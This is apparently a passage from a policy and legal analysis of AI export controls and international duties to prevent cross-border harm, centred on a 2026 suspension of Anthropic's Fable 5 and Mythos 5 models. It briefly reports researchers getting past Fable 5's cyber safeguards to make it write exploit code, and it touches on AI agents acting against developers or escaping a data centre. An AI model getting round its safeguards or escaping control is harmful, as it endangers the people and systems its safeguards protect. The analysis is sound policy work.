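The United States has worried more about how foreigners might use its exports than about whether those exports might harm them. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* counts 18 close allies in the top tier. Most other countries were in the middle tier, and the bottom tier contained states under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. The rule would have limited chip sales and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations in a training run), about ten times the scale of GPT-4. Approved companies from the top tier could have sent weights to other top-tier countries without a licence.

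The rule exempted published weights, although they are the hardest export to reverse. A company that could not get a licence to sell weights to one buyer could still have published them for anyone to use. The exemption existed because American export rules generally exclude published information, on the theory that controlling it is futile and hinders research. CSIS warned that the exemption would encourage middle-tier countries to turn to open-weight models, where China was already strong.

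The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On 23 July, President Trump then signed an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, data systems, models and applications. An action plan released the same day also encouraged open-weight models.

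The policy changed again in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

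*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, said the step raised important questions for other American AI developers.

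The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the method gave attackers almost nothing new. But this is the account of a company that wanted its product back on sale, and the company says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

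Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious weaknesses and staff to help with testing. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Meanwhile, under government pressure, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected partners the administration had approved.

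The episode was the opposite of the pesticide trade, in which countries export products they ban at home, since on paper Americans could use a model that foreigners could not. Nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones, because if criminals could get past the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one. A ban on foreigners makes more sense if the main worry is foreign intelligence services, but a spy can borrow an American's account. The order did get Anthropic to change its safeguards, but requiring the company to fix them might have achieved the same without singling out foreigners.

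### The complaint against withholding

People abroad can also object when a state keeps a useful model from them. Within two days of the order, 54 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it (Poireault 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. By 15 June the letter had about 100 signatories (Stan 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*), and critics were pointing out that the Chinese company Zhipu AI could fill the gap with its GLM-5.2 model.

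The letter's signatories also said that other available models, including Chinese ones, could find insecure code just as well. If so, the ban gave little protection, but defenders also lost little when they lost Fable 5. Its filters also blocked many ambiguous security requests, even ones that were probably defensive. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Foreign partners were still waiting for access to Mythos 5 on 30 June, after some American organisations had it back.

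A country can also hurt itself by keeping defensive tools at home. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, says that many of the developers who need such tools to protect their users are not American citizens. A programmer in Brazil may maintain free software that American banks depend on. If the programmer can't find its flaws before an attacker does, the banks are exposed too.

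Morally, refusing to sell something is usually a failure to help rather than a harm. Withholding a model can be more serious for two reasons. First, a company that has built its work around the model may suffer real damage if a foreign government switches it off overnight. Second, the model may protect against a danger that the same industry helped create. If American companies develop models that can break into foreign hospitals' computers, and thieves or rival developers obtain similar abilities, keeping the best defences for Americans leaves others exposed.

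European officials objected mainly to Europe's dependence on foreign AI. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted Europe to invest jointly in its own models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Mythos and preferred to secure access through contracts, tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. In its plan of 7 July, the Commission acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026).

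Countries with less money than Germany or France have fewer choices. Those that cannot train a large model can still download and adapt one, so Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers open weights one of their main routes to AI of their own. He also argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised tools and foreign providers with less oversight. His evidence includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But employees ignoring their employers' rules is weak evidence of how whole countries respond to export controls.

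Published weights are attractive to these buyers because no foreign government can take them away, but this also makes the weights dangerous. Suppose a model is worth 0.5 units a month to a buyer for two years, or 12 units in total, but has a 5% chance of causing 10 units of harm a month, all of it in other countries. If the developer sells only access and cuts it off after two months of harm, the expected harm is 5% of 20 units, or 1 unit. If the buyer has the weights and the harm continues for the full two years, the expected harm is 5% of 240 units, or 12 units, which is as much as the whole benefit.

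Now suppose the buyer sees a one-in-four chance that the seller's government will block access from the start for political reasons. Access is then worth about 9 units to the buyer and the weights are still worth 12, so the buyer prefers the weights, even though the rest of the world is much better off if the buyer gets only access. These numbers are invented, and old weights may become less dangerous as defences improve. But each arbitrary cut-off raises the buyer's estimate of the political risk and makes the weights, the more dangerous export, more attractive.

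Contracts like those Röttger proposes could reduce that risk if they allowed a cut-off only for stated safety reasons, applied the same test to users at home and abroad, and let an independent body check the evidence. The seller could still act quickly against a real danger. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but it thinks the June order did not follow one.

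## The legal duty to prevent harm across borders

Even if a government chooses not to protect foreigners through its contracts and export rules, customary international law forbids it to let activities under its jurisdiction or control cause significant harm to other states. Customary rules arise from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and they bind even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. When AI work moves abroad, the duty binds the host state, and also the sending state if it keeps jurisdiction over the work or controls it.

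### From a smelter to the climate

The duty to prevent harm across borders began with a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged land in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators decided that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited this rule to cases of "serious consequence" with "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, so at first it mainly helped states that had already suffered damage.

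The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, then broadened the rule. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, it held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1996 it confirmed that states must also respect the environment of areas that no state controls, such as the high seas. In 2010, in a case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that an industrial project that might cause such damage needs an environmental impact assessment first. In 2015 it extended this requirement beyond industrial projects.

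In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the Court applied the rule to climate change. It found that many states' acts can together create a risk of significant harm, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share, and that states must assess those combined effects. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another, and that climate change was too global and cumulative to fall under it.

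Advanced AI raises a similar problem because one state may sell the chips, another may host the training run and a third may be the developer's home, and each could claim that its own part was harmless. If the Court's reasoning about climate also applies to AI, that claim is not a valid defence.

The opinion is not binding, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes, but it has considerable authority. It was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Court also found that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This could help third states that had no say in a transfer. If a poor country depends too heavily on the host to complain, another state could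 complain in its place.

### What due diligence requires

The duty requires due diligence, so a state has to make a serious effort to prevent harm but does not have to succeed. A host state that supervised a data centre carefully would not breach the duty merely because an accident happened there.

Under the climate opinion, a serious effort includes laws that cover both public bodies and private companies, and officials who enforce them. A state must also seek the scientific information it needs, assess the risks, use readily available technology to reduce them and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. It must take current international standards into account, and these may come from non-binding texts as well as treaties. Voluntary AI standards could therefore gain legal weight. If most governments came to expect outside testing before a large training run, a host state that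 skipped it would find its conduct harder to defend.

The Court called the standard for protecting the climate "stringent". The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) uses the same word for greenhouse gases, which it treats as a form of marine pollution, and adds that the standard can be even stricter when pollution crosses borders. The standard generally rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. The harm from climate change is both highly probable and very serious, and the Court considered the risk indisputable based on reports by the UN's climate panel. The worst AI disasters might be just as serious, but experts disagree about how likely they are, so a court might not hold states to the same standard for AI.

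Uncertainty would not free a government from the duty, however, because the Court treats precaution as part of due diligence. A state breaches the duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", a phrase the Court took from a 2011 opinion on seabed mining. For AI, this would probably require a government to investigate the danger and adopt affordable safeguards, but not to ban large training runs. If a state has banned a run at home because the AI might escape control, the ban is itself such an indication, and the state could hardly claim later that it knew of no danger when it paid for the same run abroad.

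Customary duties are the same for all states. According to the Court, a state that is outside the climate treaties and refuses to cooperate with their members has the full burden of showing that its policies meet these duties. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government could not escape the duty by staying out of an AI agreement. Custom also requires states to cooperate in protecting the environment. They do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must try in good faith to find some form of collective action.

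How much due diligence requires of a state depends on its means. A rich state with experienced regulators must do more than a poor one, and a state that cannot obtain or act on the relevant science may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. A sending state could exploit this by moving a training run to a country with few experts, where the host's duty may be less demanding. But even a poorer host must do what it can, and the Court said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. If the sending state keeps jurisdiction or control, its own higher standard still applies to it.

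### The 2001 Articles applied to a training run

The International Law Commission worked out a more detailed procedure, which the Centre for International Law's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) reproduces. The Articles place most of the duties on the "state of origin", the state where the activity takes place or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. Whether they cover AI is disputed. Suppose they do, and a developer asks a host government on 1 January to allow a four-month training run.

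**Authorisation.** The developer needs the government's permission to start, and again for any major change, such as doubling the number of chips or giving the model access to the internet during training. The government must also apply this requirement to dangerous work already under way when it introduced the system. A state with no procedure for approving training runs would therefore not meet this first requirement.

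**Risk assessment.** The government must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. The Court leaves the content of environmental assessments largely to each state, and for greenhouse gases it accepts general assessments that cover many activities. A host could likewise assess ordinary training runs as a group and the largest individually. An assessment made in January would have to rely on earlier models, but the rule on major changes gives the government a reason to reassess if the new model shows unexpected abilities.

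The Court also mentions assessing a project's "possible downstream effects". Most of the danger from a model may come from what people do with it after training, which an assessment of the data centre alone would not cover.

**Notification.** If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, the government must send the assessment and the technical information behind it to the states likely to suffer that harm. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before it decides. The government may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but it must share as much as it can.

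The host would notify a few neighbours of a local hazard, but would have to notify every country of a global one. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a private body of legal scholars, offers a practical model. It covers harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and provides for states to notify all others, partly through international organisations. An AI register run by one such organisation could spare the host from notifying nearly 200 countries individually.

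**Consultation.** Any of the states concerned can request talks, which must aim at a fair balance of their interests. The states agree on a time limit at the start. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still approve the run, but it must take the other states' interests into account. The other states therefore have no veto, unlike under the Basel Convention's consent procedure.

The Articles could delay a four-month run by ten months. If a developer applies on 1 January and the assessment takes two months, the notices go out on 1 March and the other states have until 1 September to answer. Two months of talks would then move the start to 1 November. States could reply sooner, and a host could assess a series of similar runs together, but developers would still have a strong incentive to look for a country that ignored the Articles.

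A state that has received no notice can also start the process by giving documented reasons for thinking it is in danger. The state of origin must then either notify it or explain why it sees no need to. If the worried state is not satisfied with the explanation, it can demand talks. During the talks, it can ask the state of origin to take feasible safety measures and, where appropriate, to suspend the work for a reasonable time. This power is useful only to a country that already knows about the training run.

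**Non-discrimination.** A state must not deny people access to its courts or other procedures because they are foreign, live abroad or suffered the injury abroad. The volunteers on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents edited could seek redress in the state of origin on the same terms as its own residents. But equal access would help them little if residents have no remedy either. The rule also doesn't forbid a state from exposing foreigners to more danger than its own people, so it does not cover the double standards common in the export of hazardous products.

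The Articles also require emergency plans. In an emergency, the state of origin must warn the affected states "without delay" and by the fastest means it has. Australia's long wait to hear of the Medicare breach shows how far practice can fall short of that standard. But the duty to warn would have fallen on a government rather than on OpenAI, and a government can pass on a warning only if it requires companies to report incidents promptly.

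### Moving a hazard from one area to another

This procedure does not prevent a state from meeting its duty by sending the danger elsewhere. But for marine pollution, Article 195 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids states to transfer damage or hazards from one area to another, or to transform one type of pollution into another. A government would transfer a hazard if it moved a waste pipe from its own beaches to a neighbour's fishing grounds, and would transform the pollution if it burned the waste instead and the soot settled on the sea.

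The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea discussed Article 195 in only one paragraph of its 2024 opinion. The judges said that marine geoengineering (large-scale interventions in the sea, for example to make it absorb more carbon dioxide) would violate the article if it transformed one type of pollution into another. They did not explain what counts as a transfer, so the opinion gives little guidance on the part of the rule that matters most for offloading.

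Article 195 could apply directly to a small part of the AI industry. If a state stopped a coastal data centre from discharging hot cooling water by having it move to another country's coast, the state might be transferring a hazard in the sense the article forbids. The article is harder to apply to global hazards. If a state closes its coal plants and pays for identical ones abroad, it is unclear that any hazard has moved "from one area to another", because greenhouse gases, which the tribunal counts as marine pollution, warm and acidify the sea wherever the plants are. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable model raises the same difficulty. A rule copied from Article 195 would cover the transfer of local hazards but might miss the global ones that worry governments most. For global hazards, a better rule would forbid a state from supporting abroad what it has banned at home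 as too dangerous, unless the new site made the work safer.

Outside the law of the sea, the closest thing to a general rule is Principle 14 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference. It calls on states to cooperate to discourage or prevent the relocation to other states of activities and substances that severely damage the environment or are found to be harmful to human health. This describes offloading well, and it covers harm to health as well as to the environment. But the declaration is not a treaty, and the principle uses the word "should". The health provision also covers only activities "found" to be harmful, so it fits asbestos better than a training run whose dangers are still uncertain.

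Binding rules are narrower. The Basel Convention's rule that an exporting state keeps its duty of sound management covers only waste. The 2001 Articles have no similar rule and even list the possibility of carrying out the activity elsewhere as a factor states should weigh. The Institute of International Law's resolution doesn't forbid transfers either, and the International Court of Justice did not list such a ban among the requirements of due diligence.

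A lawyer could still argue that the general duty covers the clearest cases. If a government has legal power over a company and helps it move a forbidden training run abroad, that government has arguably not used all the means at its disposal to prevent harm. The argument is plausible, but it applies only if the sending state keeps jurisdiction or control, so it would not cover a developer that had moved its registration, staff and chips to another country.

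### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Some legal scholars think that governments already have a duty to act against the worst AI risks. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rest this duty on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They do not rely mainly on the prevention rule itself, though the two overlap because courts treat precaution as part of due diligence. Their argument has four premises:

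1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and also applies outside environmental law.
3. The principle obliges states to act against serious or irreversible threats and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from such threats, including those that private companies create.

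If all four are true, states must already regulate the development of AI.

To support the first premise, the article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows serious concern but is weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is, though the argument needs only a credible threat. The article compares AI to climate change in the early 1990s, when the science was less certain and Vanuatu's UN ambassador, Robert van Lierop, warned against waiting for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Opponents such as the legal scholar John McGinnis reply that AI's benefits are certain while the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that the principle calls on states to choose cost-effective precautions, not to judge whether AI's benefits outweigh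 its risks.

The second premise has some support from treaties on chemicals and modified organisms and from a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, all of which use precaution to protect health. But the article also cites authorities against it. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as part of general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle was limited to the environment. The climate opinion has since strengthened the principle considerably, but only within environmental law, so it does not settle whether precaution applies to a danger such as losing control of an AI system.

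The third premise depends on the wording of the Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures. Read strictly, this removes one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. Some courts have gone further. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle in finding that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate industrial risks seriously and inform the public. The international law scholar James Crawford described a weaker version in which the principle justifies regulation but need not require it. Even this version would help a government defend restrictions on dangerous AI products against a complaint under trade law.

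The article also favours making developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, since they hold most of the relevant information. It concedes that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice declined to use precaution to reverse the burden of proof.

The fourth premise gives the argument a practical advantage. Human rights courts and committees can already hear complaints about the right to life, whereas it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over a dispute about precaution alone. The right is also part of customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the human rights treaties.

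When a state offloads AI risk, it is unclear whose lives it must protect. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the subject, covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads the duty more broadly, saying in General Comment 36 that states must also regulate activities on their territory, and companies based there, when these have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. States do not have to accept that reading, and an AI disaster may be too uncertain to count as "reasonably foreseeable".

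If the hazard is global, a government's own citizens could complain without having to show that their government owed anything to people in other countries. They would still need to show that the danger was real enough for the right to life to apply.

### Whether environmental law reaches AI

The most detailed court decisions on prevention concern fumes, rivers, the sea and the climate. In its 2025 opinion, the Court repeatedly described the duty as a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer system does no obvious environmental harm, so a state could argue that the modern case law on due diligence doesn't cover it.

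The older cases suggest that the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends beyond environmental harm, though environmental law is its most developed part. The Trail Smelter award mentioned injury to people and property, and the 1949 Corfu Channel decision was about mines. But the Corfu Channel rule covers only acts that violate another state's rights, and only when the host state knows about them. A training run is not in itself such an act. An attack by the run's agents on a foreign government's systems might be, and the host state could break the rule by letting the attack continue once it knew.

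The 2001 Articles are broader in one respect and narrower in another. They define harm as harm to people, property or the environment, but they apply only to activities that cause it through their "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude harm from economic and monetary policy, and it was not thinking of software. How the condition applies depends on the danger:

| Danger from the training run | Does it have physical consequences abroad? |
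|---|---|
| Air pollution from the site's power plant crosses a border | Yes |
| An agent copies records from a foreign government's website | Probably not |
| An agent shuts down a foreign power station | Disputed, because the damage is physical but only data crossed the border |
| A criminal uses the finished model to make a biological weapon | Disputed, because the damage is physical but follows from someone else's decision |

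It would be odd if a state had to warn its neighbours about smoke but not about software that could cut off their electricity. A court could apply the duty to prevent harm to such software if it looked at the damage, but might not if it looked at how the harm crossed the border.

The Articles are also not a treaty. States have never adopted them as a convention, even though the preamble refers to "States Parties". Some of their content is binding anyway, because the International Court of Justice recognises duties to assess risks, notify and consult under customary law. The Court relied on the Commission's commentary in its climate opinion but did not adopt the six-month wait there. A host that assessed a dangerous training run and consulted the countries at risk could therefore skip the wait without clearly breaking the law, but one that made no assessment would be in a much weaker legal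 position.

No court has yet applied the Articles to AI. A case would be difficult to bring, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the states with the largest AI industries have little reason to do so. For the climate opinion, a group of small island states persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the Court for advice, which required no consent from the largest emitters. Countries that host little AI development but face its global hazards could try the same. The resulting opinion would not bind anyone, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers software.

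## What the sending state still answers for

A state that sends a dangerous AI project abroad still answers for its own part, but not automatically for what the host government or a private developer does there. The basic rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001 (reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission*, 2006). A state commits a wrong only when conduct that counts as its own breaches a duty it owes under international law, such as the duty to prevent cross-border harm. A sending state may therefore be responsible if it controls the work, knowingly helps the host to break the law or fails to regulate its own companies. Some scholars think it should also answer for the hazardous technology it exports.

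### Control over the work

A state answers for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they are abroad or exceed their orders. If a national laboratory sends staff to train a model abroad and they ignore a known fault, their conduct counts as the state's. A private company's conduct usually counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

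Funding alone does not amount to control. The United States financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice found it not responsible for their violations of the laws of war because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. The Court kept this strict test in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. By the same reasoning, a government that gives a developer a grant for a training run abroad is not responsible for the developer's mistakes. It might be responsible if its officials chose the training method and approved each stage, provided the mistake happened in work they directed.

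This gives officials a reason to avoid involvement in a risky project. But a state must also prevent harm from activities under its jurisdiction, even if a company makes all the decisions. A government with jurisdiction over the developer could therefore breach that duty by deliberately asking no questions.

These rules cover people's conduct, so it is unclear how they apply to an AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes. A court would probably ask what the staff in charge had done to contain it.

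### Helping another state to break the law

Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another in a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had it acted itself. The International Court of Justice recognised this rule as customary law in 2007. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016), a study of military and counterterrorism cooperation, explains how the conditions work.

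Suppose a state bans a training run at home and funds one abroad, and the host government approves it without assessing the danger to other countries. If the duty to prevent harm covers AI, the host has broken the law. Whether the sending state shares responsibility depends first on what it did. According to Moynihan, assistance can include technical help and financial support such as export credit guarantees, so a loan guarantee for the data centre could qualify. Political approval normally doesn't qualify, and on the traditional view neither do omissions, so a government that merely lets a company leave has not assisted anyone.

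The help must also go to another state. If the money goes straight to a private developer, the sending state can say that it helped a company, not the host government. Just Security discusses a similar problem with aid to armed groups and describes a high legal risk for states that help such groups commit internationally wrongful acts. That argument is harder to make about AI developers because most duties under international law bind states, not companies.

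The assistance must have contributed to the wrongful act but need not have been essential to it, so the funding state can't escape responsibility simply because somebody else would have paid. The Commission's commentary is inconsistent about how much contribution is enough, mentioning a significant one in one place and a minor one in another. Moynihan thinks the Commission's later work favours "significantly". The funding state's better defence is that its grant paid for the training run but did not cause the host to skip the assessment. That defence would be weaker if the grant depended on quick approval.

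The required state of mind is also disputed. Article 16 requires only that the helper know the circumstances, but the commentary adds that it must give the help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act. If this means the helper must want the host to break the law, few funders would be responsible, because most want a working model and don't care how the host approves it. A ban at home shows the sending state knew about the danger, but not that it knew the host was neglecting its duties. Moynihan advises governments to make thorough enquiries before giving assistance, to attach conditions to it and to monitor what follows.

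Article 16 covers only duties that both states share, because the act must be wrongful for both. The United States has not joined the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, so Article 16 would not make it responsible for helping another country breach that treaty. Customary duties bind both states, so this limit does not exclude them.

Article 16 does not apply if the host has acted lawfully. A poor host with few experts owes a less demanding duty of care, so it may meet that duty and still supervise the run badly. The richer state that paid for the run would not have helped anyone break the law, even though its choice of host made an accident more likely.

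Even if all the conditions are met, the assisting state is responsible only for its own contribution to the harm, which the law has no formula for measuring. But a state that directs and controls the host's wrongful act is responsible for the whole act under Article 17.

### Companies that operate abroad

Governments may usually regulate what their companies do in other countries, but it is less clear that they must. According to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids such regulation. But in 2017 the UN committee that monitors economic, social and cultural rights said that states must take reasonable steps to stop companies they can control from violating those rights abroad. States do not have to accept the committee's interpretation.

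The law on deep-sea mining is a clearer model. A company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that the sponsor must pass suitable laws and enforce them. A sponsor that does so is not liable for damage the company causes, even if the company can't pay. The judges held that rich and poor sponsors have the same general responsibilities, because they feared companies would otherwise seek out the state that supervised them least.

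A similar rule for AI would require a developer to get its home state's approval before a large training run in any country. But a data centre, unlike the international seabed, is in some state's territory, so the home state could argue that the host state is responsible for supervision.

Home-state officials also can't inspect a foreign site without the host's consent. They can still make the company hand over test results at its headquarters, require it to let in outside auditors, and fine it if it refuses. A 2017 French law requires large companies to plan how to prevent serious harm to people and the environment by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers worldwide. But it covers only companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries, and a company can train a dangerous model with far fewer people.

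### Answering for an exported reactor

In 1976 the American company Westinghouse applied for a licence to export a nuclear reactor to the Philippines. The site was 14 kilometres from Mount Natib, a volcano that counted as active under American standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence in 1980 without examining the danger to Filipinos. President Ferdinand Marcos's government had said that a detailed safety review would intrude on its sovereignty. An American appeals court upheld the licence.

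The commissioners also feared that if they reviewed the reactor, people would consider the United States responsible for its safety. One of them, Peter Bradford, dissented. He wanted the Commission to review the design as thoroughly as it could and share the results with the Philippines, but to refuse a licence only in extreme cases. Work on the plant stopped in 1986.

The case is the main example in *State Responsibility for The Exportation Of Nuclear Power Technology* (D'Amato and Engel, 1988), which argues that an exporting state can be liable to the importing country's people after an accident. D'Amato and Engel start from two old rules, that a state must give foreigners on its territory a minimum standard of treatment and that it may not discriminate against them in their basic rights. They think the same rules should apply outside the territory. One traditional reason for protecting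 foreigners is that they can't vote in the country that harms them, and this is at least as true of foreigners who live elsewhere.

What the exporter owes then depends on the fault:

- If the plant falls short of the exporter's own safety rules, the exporter must explain how and why in plain language, with numerical probabilities, much as a doctor obtains informed consent. The importer may then decide to accept the risk.
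- If the design is too dangerous for the planned site, or the manufacturer built the plant negligently, disclosure isn't enough. The exporting state is liable if its officials knew or had reason to know.

D'Amato and Engel expect liability only in the most egregious cases, since victims would have to prove, for example, that experts agreed the design was too dangerous. A state couldn't avoid liability by abolishing its export reviews, because the rule also covers failure to act.

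D'Amato and Engel argue that the importing government also could not waive rights that belong to its people. They compare this with old contracts in which foreign companies in Latin America gave up their home government's diplomatic protection. Tribunals held that a company could not waive a right that belonged to its government. Marcos wanted the reactor mainly for prestige, and press reports of payoffs to people close to him later proved correct, so his agreement was weak evidence of what Filipinos wanted.

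Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the International Law Commission's early work on the subject, rejected this kind of liability. He thought that states answer mainly for what happens on their own territory, and that an importer can protect itself by insisting that the exporter remain liable. D'Amato and Engel reply that people's rights shouldn't depend on what their government managed to negotiate. Another critic, the legal scholar Daniel Magraw, warned that liability would reduce technology transfers and so hold back developing countries. D'Amato and Engel accept that fewer plants might be exported, but think this is justified to keep unsafe ones off the market.

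Their argument is weakest on existing law. They concede that a duty to do justice to foreigners abroad "may or may not be part of customary international law", and that no other commentator had proposed this liability. Their article is therefore better evidence of what the law could become than of what it was in 1988.

Under the main nuclear liability treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a plant is liable without proof of fault. Victims bring their claims against the operator, usually in the country where the accident happened. Tran (2026) explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this gives victims one place to bring claims and the operator a strong reason to prevent accidents. But a negligent supplier may escape responsibility, which Germany and Austria objected to during the drafting of the Paris Convention.

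The case for holding exporters liable is stronger if they know more about the danger than the operator does. A developer that trains its own model abroad is both the supplier of the technology and the operator, so little is lost by making it solely liable. But if a foreign company buys a model whose maker has hidden a serious flaw, sole operator liability would make the buyer pay for a danger it couldn't have discovered. An AI treaty could still let victims claim from one company and let that company recover the money from a supplier or government that concealed the flaw.

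### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre in one country where another country's law governs the data or the systems. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it keeps backup copies of government records. The digital embassies proposed by Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be open to foreign companies as well as governments. CSIS reports that they would also let customers bypass slow regulatory procedures.

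An ordinary embassy is still the host state's territory, and its staff must respect the host's laws, but the host's police can't enter without permission. A digital embassy could weaken the host's supervision further by replacing the host's laws inside the building.

Suppose an American developer wants to do a dangerous training run in a Saudi data centre under American law. No US federal law requires permission for a training run. If Saudi Arabia also gave up its own approval procedure for the site, the developer could start without permission from either government. Both governments would probably still have duties to other countries, Saudi Arabia because the run is on its territory and the United States because it has jurisdiction over the company. An agreement between them could divide the work but could not release either from those duties.

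| Task | What the host can do | What the state whose law applies can do | What the agreement should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the run | Refuse permission to use the site | Refuse permission to the company | The run starts only if both agree |
| Inspect it | Enter the building, unless it has given up that right | Demand records, but inspect the site only with the host's consent | Joint inspections and a right of emergency entry |
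| Stop it | Cut off the electricity | Order the company to stop | Either state can stop the run at once |
| Warn other countries | Report what it sees on site | Report what the company tells it | One office with a deadline in hours |
| Answer for harm | Pay for its own failures | Pay for its own failures | Shares of any compensation |

The right of emergency entry matters most if an AI agent is escaping or a thief is copying the weights, because officials can't wait for a foreign ministry to approve a visit.

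An injured third state is not a party to the agreement, so the agreement can't limit its claims. That state could claim against either government for that government's own failures, but could not recover more than its loss. Residents near the site should keep their rights under Saudi law for local harms such as fires and polluted water, because otherwise they might have to hire an American lawyer to claim for a damaged house.

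### Paying for dangerous research abroad

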